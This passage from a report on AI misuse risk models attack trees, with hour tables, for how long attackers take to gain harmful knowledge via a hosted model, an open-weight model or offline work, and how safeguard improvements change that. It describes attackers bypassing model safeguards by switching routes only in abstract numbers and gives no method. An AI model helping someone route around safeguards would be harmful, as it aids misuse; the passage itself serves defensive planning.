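Suppose three attackers would give up after 250, 270 and 300 hours respectively. The developer first improves the account controls, which raises the total time an attack takes from 260 hours to 290. Later, 25 more hours of offline work raise it to 315.

| Hours the attacker will spend | Total of 260 hours | Total of 290 hours | Total of 315 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
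| 250 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 270 | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| 300 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The first improvement stops only the attacker with 270 hours, and the second only the one with 300. The second adds fewer hours but can stop more people. If 60 of 100 would-be attackers had 250 hours, 10 had 270 and 30 had 300, the first would stop 10 and the second 30. The developer therefore needs the experts' estimates of how much time attackers will spend.

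Attackers also differ in which routes they can take. An attacker without suitable hardware may not be able to run the open-weight model, and one with professional training may not need a model at all.

| Attacker | Total now | With 80 more hours of model safeguards | With 25 more hours of offline work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can use every source | 260 | 290 | 285 |
| Can't run the open-weight model | 260 | 340 | 285 |
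| Already has the knowledge | 200 | 200 | 225 |

Stronger model safeguards add 80 hours for the attacker who can't run the open-weight model and none for the trained attacker. Only the offline work slows all three attackers. A developer mainly worried about novices with few alternatives may have good reason to invest in model safeguards, even if they add little time in a tree drawn for a well-equipped attacker.

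### Attackers who don't know the best route

Taking the minimum time assumes that the attacker knows every route in the tree and how long each one takes. Jürgenson and Willemson state a similar assumption explicitly. Before starting, the attacker in their model draws the tree, estimates the values for every step and compares all the sets of steps that would work. A real attacker may know only one route, or discover halfway through that another would have been quicker.

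Suppose an attacker spends 50 hours on the hosted model, gets nothing useful and switches to the open-weight model. The project takes 50 + 290 = 340 hours instead of 260. An attacker who picked one of the three sources at random and stuck with it would need 350 hours on average.

An improvement can therefore have very different effects on people who know the routes and people who don't. The table compares an attacker who picks the quickest source with one who picks at random.

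| Hours added | Gain against an informed attacker | Average gain against a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to model safeguards | 30 | 27 |
| 100 to the open-weight route | 0 | 33 |
| 25 to offline work | 25 | 25 |

Lengthening the open-weight route does not slow the informed attacker, but of the three improvements it adds the most time for an attacker who picks a route at random. An attacker who has heard only of the hosted model would have to spend all 80 hours that the developer added to its safeguards.

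Adding options never increases the minimum time, but it can slow down attackers who choose badly. If another source appeared with a total of 440 hours, the informed attacker would ignore it and still need 260 hours. The average time for an attacker choosing at random would rise from 350 hours to 372.5.

A developer can't rely on attackers staying uninformed. If someone published a reliable comparison of the three original sources, attackers who had been choosing at random could all pick the hosted model. The average time they needed would fall from 350 hours to 260, even though no barrier had become weaker.
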